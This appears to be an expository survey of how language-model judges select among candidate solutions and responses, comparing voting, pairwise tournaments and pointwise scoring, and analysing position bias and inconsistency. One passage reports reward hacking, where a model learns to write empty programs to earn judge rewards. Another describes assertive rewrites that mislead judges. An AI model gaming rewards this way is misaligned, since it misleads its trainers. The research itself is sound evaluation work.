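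More solutions from the same model add little to a vote once its most common answer is clear. Even a good judge can pick a correct solution only if the model produces one. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran into this limit in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, where they generated proofs for 30 olympiad problems and had a model judge pick one per problem. Doubling the attempts by one version of their model from 128 to 256 per problem raised the total mark from 135 to 139 out of 210. Adding 64 attempts by a differently trained version raised it to 159, with about the same number of generated tokens.

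### Larger groups save calls

If seeing many candidates together helps a judge, larger groups should give better results. Toshniwal and colleagues varied the group size for QwQ's 64 solutions. The accuracy figures below are theirs, and the counts follow from the tournament.

| Group size | Calls per run | Rounds | Summaries read | Correct, one run | Correct, vote over eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
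| 2 | 63 | 6 | 126 | 72.1% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 21 | 3 | 84 | 72.6% | 73.0% |
| 8 | 9 | 2 | 72 | 72.3% | 73.4% |
| 16 | 5 | 2 | 68 | 72.1% | 73.4% |

The largest difference in either accuracy column is about one problem. The judge was no more accurate when it saw sixteen solutions at once than when it saw two, so in this test, two were enough to get any benefit of seeing solutions together. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) provides a theoretical counterpart by showing that a learned pairwise judge and a tournament suffice whenever the selection problem is learnable.

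Larger groups are still worth using because they require fewer calls. Eight full runs with groups of sixteen take 40 calls and reach 73.4%, while a single run with pairs takes 63 calls and reaches 72.1%.

It may seem odd that six rounds of pairs did no harm, since a knockout often loses a lone correct candidate. But most of these problems have many correct solutions among the 64. Suppose 30% are correct, and the judge picks the correct one in 70% of the matches between a correct and a wrong solution. If $q$ is the share of correct solutions before a round, the share afterwards is about

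$$q^2 + 2q(1-q) \times 0.7$$

The first term covers matches between two correct solutions, and the second covers mixed matches. One round raises the share of correct solutions from 30% to 38%, and six rounds raise it to about 84%. A correct solution can lose without harm as long as other correct ones remain. In practice the improvement will be smaller, because a judge that misunderstands a problem is likely to repeat its mistake across matches.

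The draw also affects the result of a knockout. This is true whether one judge decides each match or several judges vote on it, each considering one aspect, as in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026).

### How much of the gain is voting

GenSelect's judge starts by grouping solutions by their final answers. If eleven of sixteen solutions end in 45, the judge may choose one of them just because 45 is the most common answer, in which case its selection would partly be majority voting.

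The results for pairs are evidence against this. A judge that sees two solutions cannot tell which answer is common among the 64, yet it did as well as a judge that saw sixteen. The knockout format doesn't favour common answers by itself either, because if the judge chose at random in every match, each answer would win as often as it appears among the candidates, and accuracy would stay at 60.0%. The judge must therefore have been recognising correct solutions, at least with pairs. The 73.4% does come from a vote over eight runs, but the vote adds only about three correctly solved problems to the result of one run.

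*Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* gives further evidence, with judges that see eight solutions written by the small model Qwen3-1.7B. The tests are AIME and HMMT, with 30 problems each, and LiveCodeBench, where the solutions are programs and have no final answer to count in a majority vote.

| Method | AIME 2024 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 45.4% | 25.0% | 33.5% |
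| Majority voting | 63.3% | 25.0% | – |
| 1.7B judge | 48.8% | 26.7% | 34.7% |
| 1.7B judge trained to select in mathematics | 65.0% | 36.3% | 36.5% |
| 8B judge | 65.8% | 38.8% | 41.2% |
| Perfect pick | 70.0% | 53.3% | 45.6% |

On the AIME, the untrained small judge did much worse than majority voting even though it saw all eight answers, so seeing every answer is not enough to make a weak judge choose the most common one. On the HMMT, voting was no better than a random pick, while the two better judges gained 11 to 14 points, so they cannot have done it by following the majority. The trained judge had learned from sets in which at most half the solutions were correct, where following the majority would have been risky.

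The 8B judge may owe some of its lead to its ability to solve problems that the 1.7B model cannot. When it chose among solutions written by its own model, it still beat voting on the HMMT, by 55.8% to 50.0%. On code it gained only 2.5 points over a random pick, out of a possible 11.2. The selection prompt in this later work is much shorter than the original. It includes an instruction to analyze the solutions systematically but no list of aspects to consider, and the judges still improved on voting. Nobody compared the two prompts on the same problems, so we don't know how much the original list helped.

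### Pairs against single solutions

Since pairs did as well as longer lists, the main comparison is between judging two solutions together and judging each alone. GenSelect took its knockout tournament from an earlier pairwise system, *PairJudge RM* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2025). The judge in PairJudge RM, a model with 7 billion parameters, reads two solutions with different final answers, reasons about both, and labels each one correct or incorrect. If only one is labelled correct, it advances. If both are, the system picks one at random, and if neither is, both are eliminated. Solutions with the same answer are never compared, and the tournament stops once all the remaining solutions have the same answer.

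Liu, Yao and colleagues trained this judge on 432,000 examples from tournaments judged by Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, keeping only judgments in which both labels were correct. On MATH-500, a set of 500 school problems, the tournament averaged 73.0% over three solution writers, compared with 69.4% for majority voting and 66.3% for the best of the scoring models they tried. On harder olympiad problems, it led voting by only about one point, and voting scored higher in two of the nine settings.

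When trained on the same problems with equal computation, a pairwise judge labelled solutions correctly 67.3% of the time and a pointwise judge 62.3%. The two answers in every test pair differed, so at least one had to be wrong, and only the pairwise judge had this information.

Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, extended the comparison to programming and made it more flexible. In their method, the model that wrote the solutions reads two of them and rates both from 1 to 10. A narrow win counts for less than a clear one. If solution $i$ gets $r_i$ and its opponent gets $r_j$, the match has the weight

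$$w_{ij} = \max\left(\frac{|r_i - r_j|}{9},\ \tau\right)$$

where $\tau$ is a small minimum, and the solution's standing is its weighted share of wins. A solution that wins one match 9 to 3 and loses another 5 to 6 has weights of 0.67 and 0.11, so its standing is 0.67 / 0.78, or 0.86. An ordinary win rate would give it 0.5. After every solution has had a few matches, the system pairs those with similar standings, as in a Swiss chess tournament, because matches between near equals are the most informative. On one programming test this gave 76.3%, against 72.5% with random pairs.

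With sixteen solutions per problem, pairwise judging beat a single round of pointwise scoring in all the main tests. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on CodeContests, a set of contest programming problems, rose from 66.1% to 73.3%. In a test on 300 real software faults from GitHub, the judge chose among eight fixes by Gemini 2.5 Flash. It picked a working fix 33.3% of the time when it compared pairs and 28.3% of the time when it scored each fix separately. The first fix worked in 26.3% of cases.

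Ties explain part of the difference. On one programming problem, the pointwise judge gave 10 out of 10 to twelve of the sixteen programs, although only four were correct, and the system chose one that was too slow. On another problem, the judge gave the only correct program 8 and a wrong one 10, so breaking ties would not have helped, but pairwise comparison found the correct program.

The comparison was not quite even, since the pairwise judge could use up to 48 calls for sixteen solutions and the pointwise judge used sixteen. Singh and colleagues also tested a 4-billion-parameter model with a total budget of 64 calls, and it reached about 45% with pairs and 33% with separate scores. However, the pointwise system used its extra calls to write 32 solutions and score each once. Lail and Markham's results suggest that scoring sixteen solutions three times each, which the test did not include,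 would have been a stronger alternative.

Pairwise judging still did better than pointwise judging after training. Singh and colleagues trained the small model to both write and judge programs, once with pairwise verdicts and once with pointwise ones, and the pairwise version chose better by 6.5 to 7.3 points on three tests. Training both skills together can lead to reward hacking. If the model earns rewards for recognising two wrong programs, it can learn to write empty programs, which are easy to recognise as wrong. The researchers prevented this by training the judge only on pairs with at least one correct program.

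Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *OpenDeepThink*, tested repeated pointwise judgments. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 20 programs for each of 64 hard contest problems, and 11% of the programs were correct. Judging each program 14 times led to a correct choice on 26% of the problems, while their pairwise system reached 50%. Most of that gap comes from the pairwise system also rewriting the programs three times. On the original programs, 40 comparisons per problem, combined with the Bradley–Terry formula, led to a correct choice on 23% of the problems. Comparison was about as accurate as repeated scoring and used one-seventh as many calls.

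In a fairer test, the pointwise system could also rewrite its programs. The final sets were then similar, with 33% of programs correct for the pointwise system and 36% for the pairwise one. But the pointwise judge chose correctly on 41% of the problems and the pairwise judge on 50%, a difference of about six problems. The gap was much wider on 500 single pairs, where comparison scored 86% and separate judgments scored 59%. The advantage on pairs again shrank when the judge had to choose one program from a larger set.

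A system can apply a form of voting to code by running all the programs on the same inputs and grouping those that behave alike. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) compared such grouping with pointwise scoring, pairwise comparison and a scalar reward model. Each of these three judges failed to beat grouping for at least one of the models that wrote the programs. Pairwise comparison also used about 7.6 times as many prompt tokens as pointwise scoring.

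### Proofs

A proof has no final answer to count and no program to run, so choosing among proofs depends entirely on the judge. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) compared pairwise GenSelect, in which the judge compares every pair of proofs, with averaging 32 pointwise judgments per proof. Two earlier studies had disagreed about which method was better. This one tested both methods with two judges on two sets of proofs and found no consistent winner. The sets covered 60 and 29 problems, so a single problem in the smaller set changes the result by 3.4 percentage points. Giving the judge a reference proof or a marking scheme did not improve selection by either method.

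A combined method uses a knockout to reduce the field and repeated pointwise judgments to choose among the remaining candidates. On one olympiad problem with 256 candidate proofs, the knockout cut the field to 16, and the judge assessed each of these 32 times. The combined method found a correct proof in half the attempts, while GenSelect without the extra judging never did. This result comes from a single problem, chosen because it was at the limit of what the model could solve.

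Moshkov and colleagues, who include two of GenSelect's original researchers, used pointwise scores for the final choice in their system for the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. The search left at most three proofs per problem. Three versions of the model each gave every proof 16 scores from 0 to 7, and the system submitted the proof with the highest mean across all 48 scores. It earned 30 points out of 42, one more than a gold medal required. They did not compare this method with pairwise selection, and with so few proofs left, the model calls that a tournament saves hardly matter.

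The system lost points on two problems, where the official graders gave its proofs one point each, less than its own judges had given them. A separate jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 also overrated these proofs. In the development tests, the three versions of the model gave one wrong proof full marks in all 24 of their judgments, so averaging more of their scores would not have exposed the error.

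## One set of responses judged in five formats

In mathematics and programming, judges that compared solutions usually chose better than judges that scored them one at a time. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) found the opposite with general prompts. They had three language models judge the same 15,406 responses in five formats, and the judges picked the best response most often when they scored each one separately from 0 to 100.

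The researchers wanted to know how a developer should choose training data. A common method is to have a judge assess a large pool of responses, then train a model on the ones it rates highest. The researchers took their pool of 4,000 prompts, with almost four responses each, from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts that several models have answered.

Three of the formats are pointwise: accept or reject, a rating from 1 to 5, and a score from 0 to 100. In the other two, the judge reads a pair of responses and gives one of five verdicts, from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". One compares every candidate with a fixed response, called the anchor. The other compares every pair of candidates for a prompt once and ranks the candidates by their average result, with a clear win worth 0.88, a slight win 0.73 and a tie 0.5.

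In every format, the prompt tells the judge to consider helpfulness, correctness, completeness and clarity, and the judge returns only a verdict, with reasoning switched off. The formats differ in whether the judge sees one response or two and in how it expresses its verdict.

The table shows how often each judge's first choice had the top GPT-4 score for its prompt in the original collection. A random pick would do so 35.7% of the time, which is high for sets of about four responses because two or more share the top score in 28% of prompts.

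| Format | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.5-9B | Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | Prompts with a tie for first place (DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 50.5% | 50.5% | 48.1% | 78% |
| 1 to 5 | 58.2% | 57.2% | 48.3% | 60% |
| 0 to 100 | 60.7% | 61.6% | 53.7% | 45% |
| Comparison with a fixed response | 52.6% | 52.6% | 39.6% | 23% |
| All pairs | 54.4% | 53.6% | 37.8% | 5% |

Among the pointwise formats, agreement rose as ties became rarer. Comparing all pairs almost eliminated ties for first place but still led to worse choices than rating each response from 1 to 5, so fewer ties do not guarantee better choices.

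Across the fifteen combinations of judge and format, the format accounted for 97% of the variation in how often two responses tied, and the judge for less than 1%. This is partly inevitable, because a judge using a format with only two possible verdicts must tie at least half of all pairs.

Kendall's tau-b, a common statistic, would have hidden the problem. It measures how well two rankings agree and adjusts for ties. By this measure, accept or reject was the best format for DeepSeek and Nemotron. Gondara and colleagues explain why with an example in which the reference ranks three responses a, b, c. A judge that accepts a and b and rejects c gets a tau-b of 0.82, because the formula partly discounts the pair the judge left tied. Tau-a, a simpler version without the adjustment, gives 0.67. A system using these verdicts would pick a, the best response, only half the time. The researchers recommend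 tau-a or top-1 agreement for checking a judge that has to select.

### Why 101 scores amount to about ten

The 0 to 100 scale has about twenty times as many values as the 1 to 5 scale, but the judges used only 33 to 37 different values. DeepSeek chose a multiple of five 99.6% of the time, and 70% of its scores were 85, 75, 45 or 65.

Counting the values a judge uses overstates how finely it scores, because a value that appears twice counts as much as one that appears thousands of times. The effective number of levels corrects for this:

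$$D = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of responses that get score $i$, and the sum is the probability that two randomly chosen responses get the same score. Suppose a judge gives 85 to half the responses, 75 to a quarter and 65 to a quarter. The sum is 0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625, or 0.375, so the three scores separate responses as well as about 2.7 equally common scores would.

By this formula, the 0 to 100 scale had the equivalent of 7.0 levels with DeepSeek, 8.2 with Nemotron and 9.9 with Qwen. With a related formula that gives rare scores more weight, the range is 9.1 to 12.4. The 1 to 5 scale had the equivalent of 3.3 to 4.4 levels, so the longer scale gave two to three times the resolution.

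The scores are coarse partly because the system read only the most likely score each time. On RewardBench, Wang and colleagues instead took the probability-weighted mean of GPT-4o's scores and rounded it to a whole number. Changing the scale from 1–9 to 1–99 reduced ties between these rounded means from 16% of cases to 3% and raised accuracy from 85.2% to 86.5%. A long scale can therefore help if the system uses the judge's probabilities.

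The best scale for selection may not be the best for other purposes. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared scales on six benchmarks and found that language models' scores matched human scores most closely on a scale from 0 to 5 and least closely on one from 0 to 10. The study did not measure how well models select the best response with each scale.

### Telling preference from position

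Gondara and colleagues separated each judge's preferences from its position bias by running 500 comparisons per judge in both orders. They turned each verdict into a number, from +2 for "A much better" to −2 for "B much better". If $q$ is the judge's preference for the candidate over the anchor and $b$ is its bias towards slot A, then

$$v_1 = q + b \qquad\qquad v_2 = -q + b$$

where $v_1$ is the verdict with the candidate in slot A and $v_2$ is the verdict with the candidate in slot B. The preference changes sign because it moves with the candidate, while the bias stays with the slot. Half the difference between the verdicts gives $q$, and half their sum gives $b$.

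For example, a judge might rate A slightly better (+1) when the candidate comes first and much better (+2) when the anchor does. Then $q$ is (1 − 2) / 2, or −0.5, and $b$ is (1 + 2) / 2, or 1.5. The first verdict alone would count as a win for the candidate, although the two verdicts together slightly favor the anchor.

| Judge | Average preference for the candidate (q) | Average bias towards slot A (b) | Tie when comparing a response with itself |
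|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | −0.52 | −0.33 | 95.8% |
| Qwen | −0.16 | −0.33 | 99.6% |
| Nemotron | −0.07 | +0.89 | 42.3% |

The negative preferences were expected, since the anchors had above-average GPT-4 scores. DeepSeek and Qwen leaned slightly towards the second slot, and Nemotron leaned strongly towards the first. Nemotron's preferences also had little to do with quality, with a correlation of 0.10 with the difference in GPT-4 scores, compared with 0.44 for DeepSeek and 0.37 for Qwen.

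The last column comes from a simpler test, in which the judge compares a response with an exact copy. The test detects Nemotron's position bias, but a developer who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the other two judges had none, because they almost always rated the copies as equal. The two-order method also has limits, because it assumes that the five verdicts are evenly spaced and can understate a bias that pushes verdicts to the end of the scale.

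In the all-pairs format, this bias affected some candidates more than others. The judge saw each pair in only one order, and the candidate listed earlier was always in slot A. In a set of four, the first candidate was therefore in slot A for all three of its comparisons and the last for none. Suppose the four are equally good and the judge always rates A slightly better. The first then averages 0.73, the second 0.58, the third 0.42 and the last 0.27, so a slight bias determines the whole ranking.

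In prompts with four candidates, Nemotron selected the first one listed 67.5% of the time, and DeepSeek selected the last one 44.6% of the time. Without position bias, each figure would be about 25%, because the listing order was almost unrelated to quality.

The fixed-response format has a different weakness. Every candidate appears in slot A, so a constant bias raises or lowers all their scores together. The exception is the anchor, which is also a candidate but gets an automatic tie for the comparison with itself. For a set of four, the anchor is the second-best response by GPT-4's scores. If DeepSeek's lean towards slot B prevents a narrow win for the best response, the anchor can finish first, and the choice counts as wrong.

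### How far the result counts against comparison

Position bias probably explains a good part of the poor result for all pairs. The 0 to 100 scale beat all pairs by 15.9 points with Nemotron, the most biased judge, and by 6.3 and 8.0 points with the other two. But nobody repeated the full set of comparisons in both orders, so we don't know whether balancing the order would have closed the gap.

The reference may also favour scoring, because it consists of numerical scores from GPT-4. MT-Bench has the opposite problem, since its human choices between pairs may favour comparison. Because the reference comes from GPT-4, the percentages measure agreement with an older language model, and that model's errors count as correct answers.

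Landesberg found a large advantage for comparison when GPT-5 chose between two responses, but that judge was probably much stronger than these three. Together, the two studies suggest that comparison needs a capable judge and a balanced order. The experiment by Gondara and colleagues is good evidence that pairwise comparison without a balanced order can produce worse choices than separate scores.

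The researchers tested whether the format affects a model trained on the selected responses. For each format, they took DeepSeek's first choice for every prompt, kept the top 10%, 25% or 50%, and trained a model with 4 billion parameters on them. Three runs of each version and several baselines made 66 models in total. Each model answered 300 new prompts, and four other judges compared its answers with the highest-scored UltraFeedback responses, seeing each pair in both orders.

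When the researchers kept half the prompts, models trained on responses chosen by 1 to 5 ratings won 5 to 11 percentage points more often than models trained on randomly chosen responses. However, no format beat another under more than one of the four judges. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 3 to 5 points, so smaller ones may exist. The accept-or-reject format did worse than the 1 to 5 scale in all twelve comparisons, which suggests a small disadvantage.

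When the researchers kept 10% of the prompts, two formats' selections overlapped by only 2% on average. Many different selections were evidently good enough to train on. The test also required the system to rank the winners from different prompts. All-pairs results are a poor basis for that ranking, because a response that beats three weak rivals scores as high as one that beats three strong ones.

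### Ranking whole systems

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) reports a much better result for comparison, but in a different task, ranking whole systems by their average results over many questions. In the main experiment, nine judges scored answers from 42 systems on a scale from 0 to 5. Each system was one of 14 models with one of three sets of instructions.

A system's average score from one judge can mislead because some of the questions happened to suit it. This matters less as the number of questions grows. But the judge may also like that system's answers more than other judges do, and further questions don't correct this because the same judge marks them all. Reliability, the share of the variation in measured averages that reflects differences between the systems themselves, therefore has a ceiling:

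$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2}$$

Here $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance between systems, and $\sigma_{sj}^2$ is the variance caused by individual judges favouring particular systems. If these are 0.04 and 0.01, a single judge's reliability cannot exceed 0.8, however many questions it marks. Averaging two judges halves the second term and raises the limit to 0.89.

The ceiling on the MT-Bench questions was 0.600 with all nine judges, which included a deliberately weak one and an old one. With only the six current judges, it was 0.798, and on three other sets of questions it ranged from 0.829 to 0.929. Replacing a generic scoring prompt with the benchmark's own, which has a longer scale and some reference answers, also raised the ceiling, from 0.623 to 0.798 on matched MT-Bench material.

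For the pairwise test, four judges compared 12 systems' answers to 24 questions with those of a fixed baseline, GPT-4o-mini, twice in each order. With the orders balanced, the ceiling rose to 0.986, which means the judges hardly differed in which systems they favoured. One judge was then enough to exceed a reliability of 0.9.

The difference between 0.600 and 0.986 probably overstates the benefit of comparison. The pairwise test had fewer systems and a different panel of judges, and current judges reached 0.929 on one set of questions when they scored each response separately. The systems also ranged from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5.4-mini, which makes them easier to tell apart. The pairwise ceiling stayed high without the oldest models, at 0.954 when the system's answer came first and 0.974 when the baseline's did.

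Comparison also introduced position bias. On average, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when the same answer came second. The advantage differed between systems and reached 25 points for one, so subtracting a fixed amount from every result would not remove the bias. Anand collected 53 improvements in win rate from published papers and found a median of 7.0 points, which is smaller than the average effect of coming first.

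### Why a good ranking of systems may not help to choose a response

Anand's pairwise test uses much the same format as the fixed-response comparisons of Gondara and colleagues, which did poorly at choosing responses. But Anand's test combines the verdicts from many questions into a win rate, which can separate two systems that both usually beat the baseline. For a single prompt, each candidate has only one verdict. If three of four candidates beat the baseline by the same margin, the choice among those three has to be random.

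Averaging also hides mistakes on individual prompts. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for circular preferences, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. GPT-4-Turbo produced them on 4.0% to 8.5% of prompts in four tests with three systems each. But when the researchers averaged its verdicts over all prompts, they found no circles among 20 systems. A judge can therefore rank systems consistently even though its verdicts on some prompts cannot all be right.

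Reliability also differs from accuracy, since judges that share a bias will agree with one another. Anand tested this on SummEval, a collection of news summaries rated by human experts. Going from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959, but raised the correlation with the experts' ranking only from 0.596 to 0.710. The judges identified 23% to 32% of the experts' top three systems, compared with 18.8% by chance, and adding judges or articles did not improve this.

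### Correcting for position

Position bias varies too much between judges for a single correction to suit them all. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) analysed 27 runs in which older models chose between two texts shown in both orders. The share of choices that depended on the order ranged from 8% to 84%, with a median of 40%.

A verdict can change after a swap by chance rather than because of position bias, since judges also vary from one run to the next. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models make each of 29 comparisons 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts went against its own majority. Because the order was randomised, this figure combines position effects with chance. A majority vote needed 11 runs to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from all 50.

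Recording a tie when the two orders give conflicting verdicts discards how strongly the judge preferred each response. If the judge gives response X a 90% chance of being better when X comes first and a 45% chance when X comes second, the verdicts conflict, but the average is 67.5% in favour of X. Wang and colleagues compared combining the final verdicts with averaging the probabilities before reaching a verdict, using Llama 3.1 8B, a small judge with strong position bias. Accuracy on RewardBench was 56.7% with combined verdicts and 73.1% with averaged probabilities.

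Even this average can make a biased judge look less discerning than it is. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, extend the Bradley–Terry formula with two numbers for each judge. Its sensitivity $\gamma$ describes how strongly it responds to differences in quality, and $\beta$ is its position bias:

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma\big(\gamma(s_A - s_B) + \beta\big)$$

$s_A$ and $s_B$ are the quality scores, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function used in reward-model training. If a judge nearly always picks the first response, most pairs end up close to even after averaging, so quality seems to have little influence on its verdicts. For responses of similar quality, the estimated sensitivity is about $1 - D^2$ times the true value, where $D$ is the judge's rate of picking the first of two equally good responses minus its rate of picking the second. A judge that picks the first 90% of the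 time has a $D$ of 0.8, so its estimated sensitivity is only about 36% of the true value.

Real judges followed this prediction closely. Including position in the model also improved predictions of new verdicts on all four datasets that Liu and colleagues tried. On MT-Bench, it changed the top system from Claude-v1 to GPT-4, which agrees with the human votes. The correction matters most to a developer who combines several judges and gives more weight to the ones that seem sensitive. With a single judge and balanced orders, the averaged preference still favors the better response, but less strongly. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B picked the first response more than 99% of the time. No correction helps with a judge like this, because its verdicts contain almost no information about quality.

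### Position bias with more than two candidates

Position bias can be stronger in longer lists, though it is sometimes small. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) collected 15,000 rankings by language models, each of five responses. The models ranked a response first between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, depending on its place in the prompt, which is close to the 20% expected without bias. The bias can be much stronger in very long lists. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) had models choose among as many as 160 options, and most models favoured options near the start. They did so even when the researchers reversed the numbering, so they preferred early places, not low numbers.

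A ranking method can have more position bias than another and still be more accurate. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rank lists of six or seven responses, either directly or after writing a verdict on every pair. The direct rankings had more position bias than the pairwise verdicts, but on a set of seven-response lists they matched the reference order for 86.1% of pairs, compared with 82.2% for the rankings made after the verdicts. The reference order for that set came from GPT-4o's own separate comparisons, but direct ranking was also more accurate on two sets with other references.

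Running the judge on several shuffled orders of the list and combining the results can reduce the bias. *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation* (2026) did this with a judge that assesses the factual accuracy of several candidates together. Averaging over different orders improved the judge's choices, while averaging repeated runs in the original order helped little or not at all.

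Pointwise scoring avoids effects from the order of the candidates, but the order of the possible scores can affect the result. A scoring prompt often lists these scores with a description of each, and a judge may favour scores at certain positions in the list. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared judges' usual scores with scores balanced over different orders of the list. The highest-scored candidate changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset.

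### Circular preferences

Circular preferences are a particular problem for selection because, as *Back to Blackwell* (2026) points out, every option in the circle loses to another. No ranking can then agree with all the judge's verdicts.

Xu and colleagues found that a weak judge produces many more circles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced them on 20.9% to 22.9% of prompts, close to the 25% expected if each of the three verdicts were a coin flip. GPT-4-Turbo's highest rate was 8.5%, when the three systems were about equally good. Position bias was one cause. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results gave GPT-4-Turbo 17% to 44% fewer circles than judging each pair in one random order. But some circles remained even among prompts where its verdicts did not depend on the order.

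*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 judges on 650 questions with six candidate responses each. Every judge compared all 15 pairs in both orders, for 30 verdicts per question. In the easy version, the candidates came from six models of different strengths. In the hard version, one model wrote all six, as in best-of-N.

| Judge | Pairs with contradictory verdicts, easy | Pairs with contradictory verdicts, hard | Verdicts to change for a consistent ranking, hard |
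|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 4.1 of 30 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 6.7 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 8.9 of 30 |

The last column gives the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking. For these judges, most of the changes are due to contradictions between the two orders rather than circular preferences. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave contradictory verdicts on 25.0% of the 15 pairs, or 3.75 pairs per question, and each of these pairs requires at least one change. That leaves about 0.3 changes per question for circular preferences that would remain however the contradictions were resolved.

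A tournament can resolve some circles by using the margin of each win. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* mentions Copeland's rule, which compares all pairs and ranks the candidates by their number of wins. In a circle of three, each candidate has one win, so they tie. Suppose the judge prefers A to B with a probability of 90%, B to C with 60%, and C to A with 55%. The average probabilities of winning are then 67.5% for A, 35% for B and 47.5% for C, so A comes first despite its narrow loss to C. This works only if the probabilities reflect real differences in quality.

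Judges are also more consistent when their criteria stay fixed. Feng and colleagues suspected that judges change their standards depending on which two responses they are comparing. They had a judge write a list of criteria once for each question and then use that list for every pair. On the hard version, contradictory verdicts fell by 16.1%, and the number of changes needed for a consistent ranking fell by 11.0%. The test measured only consistency, not whether the judge chose better responses.

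## When comparison makes a judge easier to mislead

Showing a judge two responses in both orders helps correct for position bias, but not for a bias toward long or confident responses, because a response's length and tone are the same in either position.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether such preferences are stronger when a judge sees two responses together. They told a language model to rewrite responses to sound more assertive, more learned and wordy, or more polite and flattering, but to leave the facts unchanged, including any errors. For each pair of MT-Bench answers, they recorded which one the judge preferred, rewrote the other, and asked the judge again. If the judge now preferred the rewritten answer, they counted this as a flip.

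The judges were two Llama and two Qwen models, one small (3 billion parameters) and one large (70 or 72 billion) from each family. Averaged over the four judges and three styles, verdicts flipped in 35% of cases with pairwise comparison and 9% with separate scores from 1 to 7. The gap held for all twelve combinations of judge and style, with flip rates of at least 25.5% for pairwise comparison and at most 12.0% for separate scores. Larger judges were not reliably harder to mislead, as the large Llama judge flipped more often in comparisons than the small one (37.8% to 32.8%).

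A flipped verdict isn't always a mistake. The first verdict may have been wrong, and some users may prefer the politer answer. The test also had no neutral rewording for comparison, so some close pairs might have flipped after any rewrite. Because only the losing answer was rewritten, a judge biased against wordiness would have looked robust.

The researchers' other dataset, IFEval-TweakSet, avoids some of these problems. It has 400 prompts, each with three formatting rules that a program can check, and the judge is told to consider only those rules. When both responses obeyed all the rules, the correct result was a tie. Judges gave tied scores in 85% to 93% of these cases when scoring the responses separately, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% when comparing them directly. When one response broke the rules, judges generally identified it with either method. But when the rule-breaking response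 was made more assertive, the two large judges did much worse at direct comparison, especially if it broke only one or two rules, while their separate scores remained about as accurate as before.

### A visible difference against one that takes work

The proposed explanation is that comparison draws attention to whatever differs most visibly. In one MT-Bench question, half the passengers on a bus get off at the first stop and four get on. At the second stop, six get off and eight get on, which leaves 25. The task is to find how many passengers there were at the start. The correct answer is 38, because 25 − 8 + 6 − 4 = 19 is half the original number. One model answered 15, and the assertive rewrite of its answer says it is "indisputable" that 15 people boarded.

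Suppose a judge has to choose between this rewrite and a plain answer of 38. If it does the arithmetic, it should choose 38 whether it scores the answers separately or compares them side by side. If it skips the arithmetic and scores them separately, it may well give both a 7, and a random pick would then be right half the time. If it skips the arithmetic when comparing them side by side, it can still notice the difference in tone, and it will pick the wrong answer if it relies on tone.

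The results of *PersEvalBench* (2026) fit this account, though its responses were not designed to mislead by style. Five judges assessed 403 pairs in which one response made better use of what the system knew about the user. When they scored the responses separately, the better response scored higher in 63.0% of pairs, tied in 35.9% and scored lower in about 1%. When they compared the responses directly, they chose the better one in 89.0% of pairs and the worse one in 11%. Comparison made roughly ten times as many outright errors, but it was still the better way to choose, because breaking the ties at random would have brought the separate scores to about 81%.

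A third response can also change how a judge ranks the other two. Thurstone suspected a similar effect, in which a fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse. Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama 3 judges rank three responses, then replaced one response and had the judges rank them again. The other two responses switched order in 7% to 11% of cases when the replaced response came last in the prompt, and in 14% to 17% when it came first. A judge that reads each response alone cannot make this mistake.

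### Analysing each response alone before comparing

An earlier paper, *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024), found that comparison hurts judges on deceptive pairs and helps them on ordinary ones. It took 319 deceptive pairs from LLMBar-Adversarial, in which one response follows the instruction and the other looks better but departs from it. The ordinary pairs came from MT-Bench.

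They also proposed a remedy called PRePair. The judge first writes an analysis of each response without seeing the other, then uses both analyses to make a pairwise choice. The table shows how often each method agreed with the human verdict.

| Judge | Deceptive: separate scores | Deceptive: comparison | Deceptive: PRePair | Ordinary: separate scores | Ordinary: comparison | Ordinary: PRePair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
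| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 54.2% | 51.6% | 60.7% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% | 61.7% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 80.9% | 54.6% | 67.9% | 65.3% |
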